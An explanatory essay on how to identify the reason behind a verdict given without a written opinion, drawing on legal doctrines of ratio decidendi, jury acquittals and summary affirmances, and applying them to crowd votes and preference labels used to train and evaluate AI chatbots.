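# Identifying the reason behind a verdict given without a written opinion

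## What a verdict records and what an opinion adds

In common-law countries such as England and the United States, a court that settles a disputed point of law normally explains its decision in a written opinion. Later courts must decide similar cases the same way, and they use the explanation to work out which cases are similar. Many other judgments come without an explanation. A jury announces "guilty" or "not guilty". An appeal court turns down an application in a single line. Thousands of people compare two answers from a chatbot and click on the better one, and AI companies use the clicks to train and test their models. The only record of each judgment is a verdict, meaning its outcome without an explanation.

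A verdict without an opinion is hard to apply to a new case because it usually fits several reasons, and those reasons can lead to different answers. Lawyers, philosophers and AI researchers have all worked on how to find the reason, who may supply it, and whether anyone needs it.

### The parts of an opinion

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* divides a judgment into five parts: the facts, the disputed question of law, the reasoning on that question, the ruling that answers it, and the result, meaning which side won. Its example is a dispute over a trust, an arrangement in which a trustee holds property for the benefit of someone else, the beneficiary. A trustee wrongly gives the property away, and the beneficiary sues the recipient to get it back. The beneficiary argues that the property belonged to the trust, that the recipient got it through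 a breach of trust, and that she paid nothing for it. The recipient answers that the trustee had good title and the power to transfer the property, and that she didn't know about the breach. Features of a case like these, which count for one outcome and against the other, are called factors.

Suppose the beneficiary wins. The result is that this recipient must return this property. The ruling is the more general rule that anyone who receives trust property through a breach of trust, without paying for it, must return it. Lawyers call this the ratio decidendi, or ratio, the reason on which the decision rests and which binds later courts. Other remarks about the law in the judgment are obiter dicta. If the judge added that a recipient who had paid would have kept the property, that would be dictum, since nobody in the case had paid. American lower courts must obey the holdings (the binding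 part) of the courts above them but may choose whether to follow the dicta, as the Daily Journal's *What is necessary and what is wise* (2025) explains. The line between holding and dicta is hard to draw when a court gives several reasons for one decision, as in *Andrew v. White*, the article's example.

No two cases have identical facts, so a precedent (a decided case that a court uses to settle a new one) can govern only cases that match it in the relevant respects, which the ratio specifies. The ratio also limits how a later court can avoid following the precedent. A court may "distinguish" the trust case by pointing to a further fact, such as that the new recipient had already used the property as security for a loan. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the court's new, narrower ruling must then keep every factor in the earlier ratio and still support the earlier result.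 A court that does not know the earlier ratio cannot tell whether its ruling meets the first condition.

Even with a full opinion, the ratio can be hard to find. Judges rarely mark it, and when they do state it, their wording does not bind later courts. Linna and Linna (2025), in *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*, count separating ratio from dicta among the hard tasks for AI in court, because the ratio is an abstract concept and not a passage that a program could look up. In the best-known illustration, a woman fell ill after drinking ginger beer from an opaque bottle that contained a decomposing snail, and the court held the manufacturer liable although she had no contract with it. The ginger beer was a beverage, a consumable, an article for human use, and a thing that could injure someone if its maker was careless. A ratio about beverages would not cover someone poisoned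 by tinned meat, while one about articles for human use would cover a shirt that causes a rash. The court's reasoning will usually favour one level of generality, but someone who has only the outcome cannot consult that reasoning.

### What labels, tags and votes record

Some of the most widely used crowd votes on AI come from Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), a website where a person types a prompt, reads replies from two unnamed models and votes. LMSYS's *chatbot_arena_conversations*, a release of 33,000 conversations from April to June 2023, includes a question ID, the two models' names, the full text, the user's vote, an anonymised user ID, the language, two content tags and the time for each conversation. It has no field for the user's reason. Other releases keep less. In a table of raw votes on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets, each row has only two model names, the word "left",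 "right" or "tie", and a timestamp. AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, with 128,287 comparisons, converts each vote to a number: 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie, and 0 for either a loss or a vote that both replies were bad. A reply that narrowly lost to a good rival therefore gets the same score as one that the user rejected along with its rival.

Newer datasets contain far more information about the case. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) released 6,858 comparisons of websites that AI agents had built to users' instructions. Each record contains the prompt, the log of both agents' work, both finished websites and the user's label. The researchers kept only comparisons in which the user had spent between one and ten minutes with the sites. Someone studying the data can inspect nearly everything the user saw, but the label is the only evidence of why the user preferred one site.

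The labels companies collect from annotators are similar. AIKosh's *Anthropic HH-RLHF*, a catalogue entry for a dataset from the AI company Anthropic, describes pairs of model responses labelled by which is more helpful or more harmless. The words "helpful" and "harmless" identify the question the annotators answered, much as a judgment identifies the legal issue. But an annotator who marks one response as more harmless does not say what was harmful about the other.

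The two content tags in the LMSYS release are moderation decisions made by software. One comes from OpenAI's moderation service, and the other marks toxic text. Such a tag assigns a text to a class of objectionable content without recording which feature of the text put it there. A moderator with a new borderline text can only compare it with the earlier text and its tag.

Of the five parts of a judgment, these records keep the result and usually the facts and the question, but not the reasoning or the ruling. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* that each datapoint "records a *choice*, not the rationale behind it". They add that the reasons for such choices often conflict and depend on context, so there may be no single stable rule behind the labels.

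Some researchers do ask annotators for reasons. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) collected 233,319 comparisons from annotators in five countries, and 44% of the annotations include a written explanation. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), 16 annotators compared research reports and wrote one to three sentences on the dominant reason for each choice. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, De Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) had 300 people judge which of two chatbot replies was more helpful and then pick a reason from a menu: more helpful (which only repeats the question), more accurate, more concise, less harmful, or other.

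De Langis and colleagues also recorded how people read, by blurring the text until the reader's mouse moved over it. In one item, the user had asked for interesting flavourings for beef patties. The annotator rejected a reply that suggested a teriyaki marinade or a Cajun mix and chose a rambling one about mayonnaise, after lingering on its odd remark that mayonnaise is used as a weapon. The annotator may have chosen the reply because of that remark, or may have stopped at it in puzzlement and chosen the reply for another reason. The reading record is consistent with both explanations, so even a detailed record of attention can leave the reason for a choice uncertain.

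### A request for an address

A small invented case shows what depends on the missing reason. A user asks an AI assistant for the home address of a former partner. A crowd considers the request and votes that the assistant should refuse, and nobody leaves a comment. Six factors matter for requests of this kind:

| Factor | Counts for | In the decided case? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| r1: the person has not consented | refusing | yes |
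| r2: the two have a history of conflict | refusing | yes |
| r3: the user means to go there tonight | refusing | no |
| h1: the address is public | helping | yes |
| h2: the user says it is for serving court papers | helping | yes |
| h3: a court has ordered disclosure | helping | no |

The crowd may have refused because the former partner had not consented (r1) or because of the history of conflict (r2). Whichever it was, that reason outweighed the public address and the court papers together. Either reading fully explains the vote.

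Another user asks for the address of an old school friend. The friend has not consented, the address is public, and the two have never quarrelled. If lack of consent outweighed both h1 and h2 in the decided case, it also outweighs h1 alone, and the assistant should refuse. If the vote rested on the history of conflict, it does not apply to this request. The assistant may then help, but the vote does not require it to. With a fixed rule for applying precedents, one can calculate exactly which requests each reading of the vote settles.

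### Operative, stated and credited reasons

People who ask for "the reason" behind a verdict may mean any of three things. The operative reason is the consideration that actually led the judge or voter to the verdict. The stated reason is the one the judge or voter gives. The credited reason is the one later users take the case to stand for, whether or not it influenced anyone at the time.

Philosophers usually call the operative reason a "motivating" reason. Some prefer "operative", a label associated with T. M. Scanlon. *Stage Setting*, a philosophical text on reasons, explains that they do so because people believe things for reasons too, and it is odd to speak of a motive for believing. "Operative" suits verdicts, which are closer to beliefs than to actions.

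A voter can know that a consideration supports a verdict without it being the operative reason for their vote. *Reasons for Action* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2016) gives the example of someone who has two reasons to hoover early in the morning: there will be no time later, and the noise will annoy an inconsiderate neighbour. The person may accept both reasons but act on only one. Likewise, a voter can see both r1 and r2 as grounds for refusing but have only one in mind when voting.

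An operative reason can also be false. Othello kills Desdemona for an infidelity that never happened. A voter who misread the request and thought the user meant to go to the address tonight would be refusing because of r3, which is not in the case. Such mistakes are easy to imagine in crowd work, since de Langis and colleagues found that annotators disproportionately skip the later parts of the responses they judge.

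All three kinds of reason can differ in a single case. Suppose one voter refuses the request for the former partner's address because of the history of conflict (r2) but, when asked for a comment, writes that the former partner never agreed to this (r1). A developer who later turns the votes into guidelines finds the comment too sweeping, and records the ground for refusal as a lack of consent combined with a history of conflict (r1 and r2 together). Only the stated reason would then rule out sharing the old school friend's address. If the request is instead about a former partner who once fought with the user but has since agreed to share their address, which is public, only the operative reason would lead to a refusal. The developer's guideline settles neither request, because each meets just one of its two conditions.

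Lawyers make a similar distinction. The Law Project's *Ratio Decidendi and Obiter Dictum*, an Australian teaching page, separates the descriptive ratio from the prescriptive ratio. Roughly, the first is the reasoning by which a court reached its decision, and the second is the proposition that later courts must follow. The page lists the rule that unstated assumptions are not the ratio, so a consideration that influenced the judges but went unstated in their opinion would not be binding.

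A stated reason may also come long after the verdict. For *DesignPref* (2025), 13 designers revisited their earlier choices between pairs of visual designs and wrote down why they had made them. They produced 1,378 explanations for 106 pairs on which the original group of 20 had split almost evenly. These explanations are stated reasons by definition, but only further evidence could show whether they were also operative.

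### Four views of what a verdict needs

The four main views of how to use a verdict without an opinion disagree about which of these reasons it needs. The first is that it needs none, because the outcome alone can bind in new cases that are at least as strong for the same side. The second is that later users can work out the operative reason from the facts and the outcome, using methods like those lawyers use to find a ratio. The third is that a verdict can guide people only if those who judge state their reason. The fourth is that only the credited reason matters, and that later users decide what it is.

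## The view that a verdict can bind without any reason

When a crowd votes that an assistant should refuse a request, its members may agree only on the outcome. If someone writes down a single reason for the whole vote, it may be one that most of the members never had. Using only the outcome avoids inventing a reason and relies on agreement about what to do in the case, which people often reach while disagreeing about the theory behind it.

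Outcomes also affect people who never learn the reasons for them. The legal theorists Alexander and Sherwin (2010), in *Los jueces como creadores de reglas*, the Spanish translation of a 2007 essay, imagine a court that decides a dispute against A. C, who is doing much the same as A, hears of the decision and changes course. D, whose best choice depends on what C does, can now predict C's behaviour and plan around it. If courts regularly ignored past outcomes, C and D would have no basis for these plans.

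Alexander and Sherwin think this gives a later court something to weigh, but doesn't give the past outcome any authority of its own. They reject the other familiar argument, that following past outcomes treats like cases alike. A court that calls two cases alike must have a reason for ignoring their differences, and on their account that reason, rather than the past outcome, decides the later case. If A should have won, A's loss is no reason for the next person in A's position to lose too.

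### The result model

Alexander and Sherwin think that if a bare outcome can bind at all, it most plausibly binds a fortiori. A court that found for one side on certain facts must find for that side again when the facts favour it at least as much. They call this the result model of precedent. Larry Alexander had criticised the idea in 1989, and the philosopher John Horty defended it in 2004 with a formal definition. *Distinguishing and Reinterpreting in the Reason Model of Precedent* (Mullins, 2026) restates that definition.

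Take a decided case X and a new case Y. Y is at least as strong for the outcome of X if it meets two conditions:

- Y has every factor that favoured the outcome in X.
- Y has no factor against the outcome that X lacked.

In symbols, For(X) ⊆ For(Y) and Against(Y) ⊆ Against(X), where ⊆ means "is contained in". When both conditions hold, the court must decide Y the same way as X. Otherwise, X leaves the court free to decide Y either way. This test does not depend on how the first court explained its decision.

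In the request for a former partner's address, r1 and r2 counted for refusing, h1 and h2 counted for helping, and the crowd refused. The result model therefore requires refusal whenever a new request has r1 and r2 but lacks h3. Eight of the 64 possible combinations of the six factors meet this condition.

| New request | Factors | What the vote requires |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No consent, past conflict, user means to go tonight, public address | r1, r2, r3, h1 | Refuse |
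| No consent, past conflict, nothing in favour of helping | r1, r2 | Refuse |
| The decided case again, but with a court order for disclosure | r1, r2, h1, h2, h3 | Nothing: h3 is new |
| The old school friend: no consent, public address | r1, h1 | Nothing: r2 is missing |
| Past conflict, but the former partner now consents; public address | r2, h1 | Nothing: r1 is missing |

In the first two rows, the assistant should refuse whether the crowd acted on r1, on r2 or on both, because the new request contains both factors and nothing new in favour of helping. This assumes that the voters did not misread the request they voted on.

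Mullins gives another argument for treating the facts and the outcome as the firm part of a precedent. On the rival reason model, the court's reason also binds, so a precedent can settle more cases. But later courts sometimes narrow that reason by adding facts from the earlier case to it. Suppose an airline refuses to carry a passenger's leashed dog, which poses some safety or hygiene risk, and a court finds discrimination because the dog is an assistance animal. A later court that wants to rule against the owner of an unleashed assistance dog can say the first decision also depended on the leash. If a second precedent would still require a ruling for the owner, and the passenger in that case had bought a separate ticket for the animal, the court can add the ticket to the reason for that decision.

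Courts do narrow precedents in practice. The old English doctrine of common employment made workers, rather than their employers, liable for injuring fellow workers. The House of Lords avoided the doctrine by confining the earlier cases to workers engaged in the same activity. Mullins proves that if courts narrow every precedent as far as its facts allow, the reason model requires exactly the same outcomes as the result model. Mullins still gives the stated reason a role, arguing that narrowing is a limited form of overruling and that the way other cases have treated a precedent can make one reading of it hard to avoid.

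The result model applies to labelled data as well as to courts. In *Bridging Case-based Reasoning in Law and Reasoning about Classifiers*, Liu, Lorini and colleagues (2022) treat a collection of precedents as part of a classifier, a function that assigns outcomes to sets of features (here, the factors in a case). They prove that the precedents are consistent if and only if some classifier covers every combination of factors, reproduces every precedent, and never changes an outcome when a case becomes stronger for that outcome.

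Actual collections may fail this test. Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo (2025), in *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models*, give an example with two disputes over trade secrets. In both, the plaintiff had taken security measures and rivals could reverse-engineer the product. The first plaintiff had also disclosed the secret to outsiders, and won. The second had disclosed nothing and had been deceived by the defendant, and lost. A third case with all of these factors would be at least as strong for the plaintiff as the first and at least as strong for the defendant as the second, so under the result model both sides must win. Di Florio and colleagues resolve such conflicts by the rank of the court and the date of the decision, with a more recent decision from a higher court prevailing. Crowds have no higher court, so a developer with two conflicting votes would need some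 other tie-breaker, such as the size of the majority.

### Case Law Grounding

The result model leaves most new requests open, because most of them lack a factor from the past case or add a new one. In *Case Law Grounding* (first posted in 2023), Chen and Zhang (2025) tested a looser method that also uses no reasons. In this method, a person or a language model judges which past cases are close enough to count.

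First, software retrieves the 15 past cases whose text is most similar to the new one by comparing embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Next, the selector, a person or model, marks each one as a precedent or as not applying. Selectors judge only whether a past case is a good precedent, "not why it is so", because Chen and Zhang thought writing an argument for every case would take too much labour. Finally, the new case receives the most common outcome among the selected precedents. If there is a tie, or if the selector rejected all 15, it receives the outcome of the most similar case.

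Chen and Zhang tried this on two tasks. In one, participants decided whether to keep or remove comments from three Reddit communities: r/Coronavirus, r/Games and r/AmItheAsshole (where people describe personal conflicts and ask who was in the wrong). The correct answer was what the moderators had done. In the other task, participants rated the toxicity of social media posts from 1 to 5, and the correct answer was the average rating from one of two groups in an existing dataset: people who had seen toxic posts but never been a target of them, and people who had been both witness and target.

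The first task had 35 participants recruited through Reddit advertisements, and the second had 60 from the survey platform Prolific. Some participants worked from past cases and others from written rules, which were either the community's published guidelines or the instructions given to the original toxicity raters. A language model, OpenAI's gpt-4-turbo-preview, did both tasks under both conditions. The table gives the gain in accuracy from using precedents instead of rules, in percentage points. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if precedents and rules worked equally well.

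| Group | Gain for people | Gain for the language model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Toxicity: witnesses only | 16.7 (p = 0.010) | 23.6 (p = 0.004) |
| Toxicity: witnesses and targets | 19.1 (p = 0.019) | 20.8 (p = 0.006) |
| r/Coronavirus | 23.3 (p = 0.045) | 23.9 (p = 0.011) |
| r/Games | 16.0 (p = 0.029) | 32.9 (p = 0.006) |
| r/AmItheAsshole | 3.3 (p = 0.721) | 10.6 (p = 0.229) |

In four of the five groups, outcomes alone guided both people and the model much better than written rules did. In the fifth, r/AmItheAsshole, the gains were too small to distinguish from chance. Chen and Zhang suspect that its moderators are unusually tolerant of doubtful content, such as stories that may be made up, which would leave less for precedents to clarify. They had too little data to check this.

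The samples were small. Participants judged cases in batches of ten, with three batches for r/AmItheAsshole, two for r/Games and one for r/Coronavirus, so the 23.3-point gain is based on ten comments. The language model is also several generations old, and a current one might benefit more from written rules.

The advantage also seems to depend on making the precedents binding. After marking the past cases, participants gave their own verdict on the new case, which could depart from the precedents they had chosen. In the four groups where binding precedents had helped, these free verdicts were not significantly more accurate than verdicts based on rules. The pattern reversed in r/AmItheAsshole, where free verdicts beat the rules by 20.0 points (p = 0.020). Chen and Zhang conclude that binding matters, but their reported tests compare each kind of verdict with the rules, not with the other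 kind. The evidence for their conclusion is therefore weaker than the evidence that binding precedents beat rules.

The number of retrieved cases mattered less. Chen and Zhang simulated smaller sets by dropping the selections that fell outside them. Accuracy levelled off at about three cases for the toxicity witnesses and five for r/Coronavirus, but was still rising at ten for r/Games. Very small sets gave erratic results. Some of the benefit may come from counting the outcomes of similar cases, whoever selects them. Chen and Zhang plotted the accuracy of accepting every retrieved case as a precedent, but they report no p-value comparing this with the selectors' choices.

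### Choosing the factors and the precedents

Applying the result model requires listing the factors and deciding which way each one counts. Liu and colleagues take both as given, but in practice someone has to choose, and the choice changes what a verdict requires. If h3 were left off the list, a request backed by a court order would look identical to the decided case, and the assistant would have to refuse it. But if the user's tone, the time of day and dozens of other details all counted for or against helping, almost every new request would differ from the decided one in some way that means the verdict doesn't bind the assistant.

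People can disagree just as much about whether a factor favours helping or refusing. On the list, h2, the user's statement that the address is for serving court papers, is a point in favour of helping. A cautious developer might regard it as a common pretext and count it in favour of refusing. Suppose a new request has r1, r2 and h1 but no mention of court papers. On the original list, this is an easier case for refusal than the decided one, because it lacks a point in favour of helping. On the cautious developer's list, it lacks a point in favour of refusing, so the vote no longer settles the request.

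Alexander and Sherwin raise similar difficulties about courts. Suppose an opinion records only that the plaintiff was hurt while driving a car the defendant had made, and that the defendant won. Later courts that took this description as complete might feel obliged to dismiss every injured driver's claim against a manufacturer. They report Horty's answer that even a sparse description binds less than a rule does. If a plaintiff won with one factor in favour and two against, a rule naming those three factors would still cover a new case with a third factor against, but the result model would not, because the new case is weaker for the plaintiff.

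That answer leads to the other difficulty, since a court that dislikes a precedent can nearly always find a new factor. In Alexander and Sherwin's example, a driver loses a claim after a car with defective tyres breaks down on the road. Another driver is then hurt in an expensive car with defective tyres. A court that thinks the first decision was wrong can point out that the first court never mentioned an expensive car in its opinion, and find for the second driver. To show that price is irrelevant, the court would need something like a rule that a manufacturer's duty of care doesn't vary with price, and it would then be relying on a rule as well as an outcome.

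The record of a vote on AI responses often contains the full text the voters saw, so later users depend less on someone's summary of the facts. They still have to decide which features of the text are factors.

Case Law Grounding avoids the list by leaving the matter to the selectors, case by case. *Bad Beginnings*, a critique of reasoning by analogy in law, asks how people who decide cases by comparing them with earlier ones determine whether two issues are similar. A selector who marks the former partner's case as a precedent for the school friend's may well be assuming that lack of consent was enough to justify refusing, while one who rejects it may be assuming that the history of conflict was essential. Neither has to state the assumption. Chen and Zhang's definition of a precedent adds to the problem because it covers past cases that fall on the same side of the decision boundary as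 the new one. To apply it, a selector needs some idea of how the new case should be decided.

The results count against the most sceptical reading, that selectors reach a verdict first and then pick precedents to match. If they had all done that, the binding precedents would have produced much the same verdicts as participants gave freely. But in four groups, only the binding precedents beat the rules. When comparing cases, participants may therefore have used knowledge of the group's standards that they did not use when giving a verdict directly.

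A defender of bare outcomes can admit that all these choices involve reasons but reply that they demand far less of the judges than a full opinion would. Two voters who refused on different grounds can both accept that lack of consent and a history of conflict each count towards refusing, without agreeing on which was decisive or how much either weighs. A developer can settle the list once for a whole class of requests, whereas a court has to work out a ratio for each case. Selecting precedents takes only a yes or no for each past case, and it leaves a record. Chen and Zhang point out that when two decision-makers disagree, anyone can compare the precedents they chose.

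I think this reply succeeds for requests like the first two in the table, where every plausible reading of the vote leads to a refusal.

The result model is less useful in the case of the old school friend. It leaves the assistant free to help or refuse, so a developer who wanted the crowd to decide gets no guidance. To get an answer from the vote, the developer has to know whether the lack of consent was enough by itself.

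## The view that the reason can be worked out from the facts and the outcome

A developer who needs to know whether lack of consent was enough by itself can try to work out the answer, as common-law courts do with old decisions. A later court can't ask the earlier judges for their reasons. It has to work from the facts, the outcome and whatever they wrote, and lawyers have devised methods for finding the ratio from these. Two of the best known come from the American scholar Eugene Wambaugh and the Anglo-American scholar Arthur Goodhart. American courts have also developed ways of handling verdicts and orders given without any reasons.

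### Wambaugh's reversal test

In *The Study of Cases* (1892), Wambaugh set out a test for whether a case is a precedent for a particular proposition of law:

1. State the proposition carefully.
2. Insert a word that reverses its meaning.
3. Ask whether the court could have reached the same decision if it had accepted the reversed proposition.
4. If it could, the case is not a precedent for the original proposition. If it could not, the case is.

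The idea dates back to at least 1672, when Chief Justice Vaughan said in *Bole v Horton* that an opinion was mere dictum if the opposite opinion would have led to the same judgment. Leggatt (2024) quotes the case in *Precedent in English Law*.

In the dispute over trust property, the court's ruling passes the test because the beneficiary would have lost if the court had taken the opposite view. The judge's remark about recipients who had paid does not pass, since the beneficiary would have won whatever the judge thought about them.

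The test fails when two grounds would each have been enough. Suppose the crowd refused to give out the former partner's address and thought that lack of consent (r1) and the history of conflict (r2) each justified refusing. Even if we reverse the proposition that lack of consent is enough to outweigh a public address and court papers, the crowd could still have refused because of the conflict, so under the test the vote is not a precedent for that proposition. The test rejects the proposition about conflict in the same way, so it identifies neither of the crowd's reasons.

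Only a weaker proposition passes, namely that r1 and r2 together are enough to justify refusing. A crowd that rejected it could not have refused, because r1 and r2 were the only factors in favor of refusing. But this doesn't help with the old school friend's request, which involves only r1.

Courts have generally held that when a ruling rests on two grounds, both are binding and "neither is dictum". The Daily Journal gives the example of a ruling that a statement did not break the rule against hearsay, both because nobody had offered it as true and because an exception covered it. Devlin J took the same line in *Behrens v Bertram Mills Circus Ltd*, a 1957 case about injuries caused by a circus elephant. He added that a judge may give extra reasons without wanting them to bind, perhaps because the judge isn't fully convinced by them, and that only the judge can decide which reasons those are.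 A later court has to learn the judge's choice from the language of the judgment, and a crowd that votes without comment leaves no such language.

The test can also exclude too much when a court does explain itself. *The Adjudicative Model of Precedent* (2023) discusses a dispute over the president's power to fill government posts while the Senate is in recess. The US Supreme Court ruled that the president may do so during a break within a session, and may fill posts that were already vacant. It then ruled against the president because a three-day break was too short. The first two rulings are dicta on a strict test of necessity, because the president would also have lost if the Court had decided those points the other way. The paper would count them as holdings because each could have affected a possible outcome of the case. To apply that broader test, a later court needs to know which points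 the first court decided on the way to its result, and a bare verdict doesn't record them.

*Cross and Harris on Precedent in English Law*, a standard English textbook, defines the ratio in a way that avoids the problem of double grounds. As Leggatt quotes it, the ratio is any rule of law that the judge "expressly or impliedly" treated as a necessary step towards the conclusion. A rule the judge treated this way counts even if different reasoning would have led to the same conclusion. This definition is closer to the operative reason than Wambaugh's test, but it also depends more on having an opinion to read.

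### Goodhart's material facts

Goodhart's article *Determining the Ratio Decidendi of a Case* (1930) offered a method for finding the principle of a case that can work without an opinion. Courts follow many reported cases that contain little or no reasoning, so Goodhart looked for the principle in the facts the judge treated as material and the decision based on them. He did not treat the judge's stated reasons or rule as the principle, though a reader could still use the opinion to learn which facts the judge thought mattered.

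Goodhart used *Rylands v Fletcher*, decided in the 1860s, as one of his examples. Water escaped from a reservoir on the defendant's land and flooded the plaintiff's mine. The contractors who built the reservoir had been careless, but the court left this out of the facts it relied on. Goodhart inferred that the carelessness was immaterial, and that the case therefore made the defendant liable even if no one was at fault. This did not settle the rule's full scope, and Leggatt notes that lawyers have argued ever since about whether it requires an abnormal use of land and whether the claimant must own land nearby.

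That inference depended on comparing the record with the opinion. When there is no opinion, nobody can tell what the court chose to leave out, and Goodhart gave two default rules:

- Facts of person, time, place, kind and amount are immaterial unless the court says that they are material.
- All the other facts in the record are material.

The first rule removes the two people's names, their city and the date from the facts of the crowd's vote. It may also remove their past relationship as a fact of person, although many voters probably thought it important. The second rule keeps everything else: the lack of consent, the past conflict, the public address and the court papers. The principle of the vote is then that an assistant should refuse when all four are present.

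Goodhart held that a precedent binds directly only when the material facts of the two cases are identical. On this view, the vote would directly govern only one of the 64 combinations of the six factors, the one in the decided case. It would not directly govern even a request with r1, r2 and no factors in favour of helping, because that request lacks the public address and the court papers.

Goodhart allowed that a case can be a useful analogy even if it isn't a direct precedent. Lücke, who considers Goodhart's theory the best account of the ratio so far, builds on this. He takes the "facts" to be the actual facts of the precedent, which later courts extend by analogy, rather than classes of facts from which they deduce an answer. He takes "material" to mean important for justifying the decision. Extending the vote by analogy to every request with at least as strong a case for refusal would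 cover the same eight combinations as the result model, which again don't include the school friend's request.

So when there is no opinion, Goodhart's method keeps both r1 and r2 instead of choosing between them, which makes the precedent safe but narrow. A court that dislikes a precedent can exploit this. Leggatt recalls Lord Denning saying that an earlier House of Lords case about a paint shop was decided on its particular facts and would bind only if there was "another such paint shop anywhere". Julius Stone made the opposite complaint, that the method yields many principles because one can describe each material fact broadly or narrowly.

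### Facts against arguments in real judgments

The traditional alternative to Goodhart's view is that the ratio lies in the court's own argument, so a verdict without an opinion has no ratio. *What About the Precedent* (Valvoda, Pimentel and colleagues, 2021) attributes this alternative to Lord Halsbury. The attribution is loose, since Halsbury also said in *Quinn v Leathem* (1901) that a case is authority only for what it actually decides.

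Critics of equating the ratio with the judge's formulation of the law point out that opinions are often poor guides. *Ratio Decidendi and Rules of Law* examines four reasons for not equating the two: the judge may not have laid down any rule, the rule may be too wide, it may be too narrow, or several appeal judges may have stated unrelated rules.

Valvoda and colleagues tried to measure which view better describes practice at the European Court of Human Rights. The court has no formal doctrine of binding precedent, but in practice it follows its earlier decisions, and its judgments have separate headings for the facts and the law. They trained three versions of a language model, Longformer, to predict which articles of the European Convention on Human Rights the court would find that a state had violated. One version was given only the facts of the new case. The other two were also given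 the outcomes of the cases that the judgment cited, together with the facts of those cases in the "Goodhart" version and their arguments in the "Halsbury" version. The researchers used 7,627 cases for training and 982 for testing.

The measure was how much each version reduced uncertainty about the outcome, in nats, a unit of information equal to about 1.44 bits.

| What the model saw | Remaining uncertainty (nats) | Reduction (nats) | Share of uncertainty removed |
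| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Facts of the new case only | 2.99 | – | – |
| Plus facts and outcomes of cited cases | 2.81 | 0.18 | 6% |
| Plus arguments and outcomes of cited cases | 2.68 | 0.31 | 10% |

The arguments were therefore about 1.7 times as informative as the facts, a statistically significant difference. (The paper's abstract gives 0.38 nats for the arguments, but the measurements in its results section imply 0.31.) The facts still helped, which is mildly encouraging for anyone who has only facts and outcomes. But no version received only the outcomes of the cited cases, so some of the 0.18 nats attributed to the facts may have come from the outcomes.

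The pattern also varied by subject. For Article 3, which prohibits torture, arguments removed 17% of the uncertainty and facts 10%. For Article 2, on the right to life, facts removed 22% and arguments 15%. Facts also removed more uncertainty than arguments for Article 4 on slavery and forced labour, Article 9 on freedom of thought and Article 11 on freedom of assembly. Valvoda and colleagues suggest that where a concept is hard to pin down, judges have no satisfactory legal test to follow and match cases on their facts instead. There were too few cases for each article to test these differences for significance.

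The model received very little of the precedents. Each judgment cited about ten other cases from the collection, and their combined outcomes and text had to fit into 512 tokens, a few hundred words. The "arguments" also discuss the facts, in terms that already show which ones the judges thought relevant. A text may also help to predict an outcome without being what binds the court. The study modestly supports the view that losing the opinion means losing useful information, but it can't settle what a ratio is.

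### Jury acquittals

American criminal juries normally announce only "guilty" or "not guilty" on each charge. Their verdicts don't bind courts in other people's cases, but an acquittal can prevent the government from reopening an issue against the same defendant. To apply that rule, a court has to determine which issues the jury decided.

The leading case is *Ashe v. Swenson* (1970). Three or four masked men broke into a basement in Missouri and robbed six poker players. The state tried Bob Ashe for robbing one of them, Donald Knight, and the jury acquitted him. Six weeks later it tried Ashe for robbing another player, presented stronger evidence identifying him, and won a conviction. The Supreme Court held that the second trial had violated the constitutional ban on trying someone twice for the same offence.

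The Court told judges to examine the pleadings, the evidence, the jury instructions and anything else relevant from the first trial, and then ask whether a rational jury could have based its verdict on an issue other than the one the defendant wants to keep from being tried again. At Ashe's first trial, nobody seriously disputed that the robbery happened or that Knight lost property in it. The judge also told the jury that the theft of any money from Knight would be enough, and that Ashe would be guilty if he was one of the robbers, even if he had not personally robbed Knight. The only question left was whether Ashe was one of the robbers. The jury must have found that the state had not proved he was, and that finding applied whichever victim the state named.

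The record is often consistent with more than one reason for the verdict. In *Dowling v. United States* (1990), a jury had acquitted Dowling of charges arising from a break-in at a woman's home, and prosecutors later used her testimony about it at his bank robbery trial. Dowling argued that the acquittal had established that he was not the intruder. The Supreme Court held that he had to show this and had not. There were signs that his presence in the house had not really been in dispute at the first trial, so the jury might have acquitted him for another reason.

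In this way, a court credits the jury with a reason, which may not be the one the jurors had. Some of Ashe's jurors may have acquitted out of sympathy, or because they disliked the prosecutor. The Court asked what a rational jury must have found and did not try to discover what these jurors thought.

The assumption of rationality fails when a jury contradicts itself. In *Bravo-Fernandez v. United States* (2016), prosecutors accused a businessman of bribing a Puerto Rican senator with a trip to a boxing match in Las Vegas. The jury convicted both men of bribery but acquitted them of conspiring to commit it and of travelling to further it. All the charges depended on whether the bribery had taken place. An appeal court then overturned the convictions because the judge had explained the law to the jury incorrectly. The two men argued that only the acquittals now remained, and that these showed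 the jury had found no bribery.

The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. The jury had still returned both verdicts, and the later reversal of the convictions didn't show which of them reflected the jury's real view. The Court distinguished this from a charge on which a jury fails to agree. Under *Yeager v. United States* (2009), judges ignore such a charge when interpreting an acquittal, because a jury that reaches no verdict on a charge hasn't decided anything about it.

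### Summary affirmances

An appeal court sometimes upholds a lower court's judgment in a line or two, without hearing full argument or giving reasons. When the US Supreme Court does this in an appeal it must decide, lawyers call the ruling a summary affirmance, and it is binding. The lower court has usually written an opinion, but the Supreme Court may not have agreed with it.

The Supreme Court rejected that assumption in *Mandel v. Bradley* (1977). Maryland required independent candidates to file their supporters' signatures 70 days before the party primaries, many months before the general election. A lower court struck the deadline down, relying on *Tucker v. Salera*, in which the Supreme Court had summarily affirmed a judgment against an early deadline in Pennsylvania. But Pennsylvania had also given candidates only 21 days to collect signatures, while Maryland set no such limit.

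The Court explained that the affirmance in *Salera* had upheld the judgment without necessarily adopting the reasoning behind it. The affirmance prevented other courts from reaching the opposite conclusion on "the precise issues presented and necessarily decided", so no court could now uphold the Pennsylvania provision. But the early date and the short collecting period might have been unconstitutional only in combination, so the affirmance didn't establish that an early date was unconstitutional by itself. The Court sent the Maryland case back for a finding on how hard it was for independents to qualify there.

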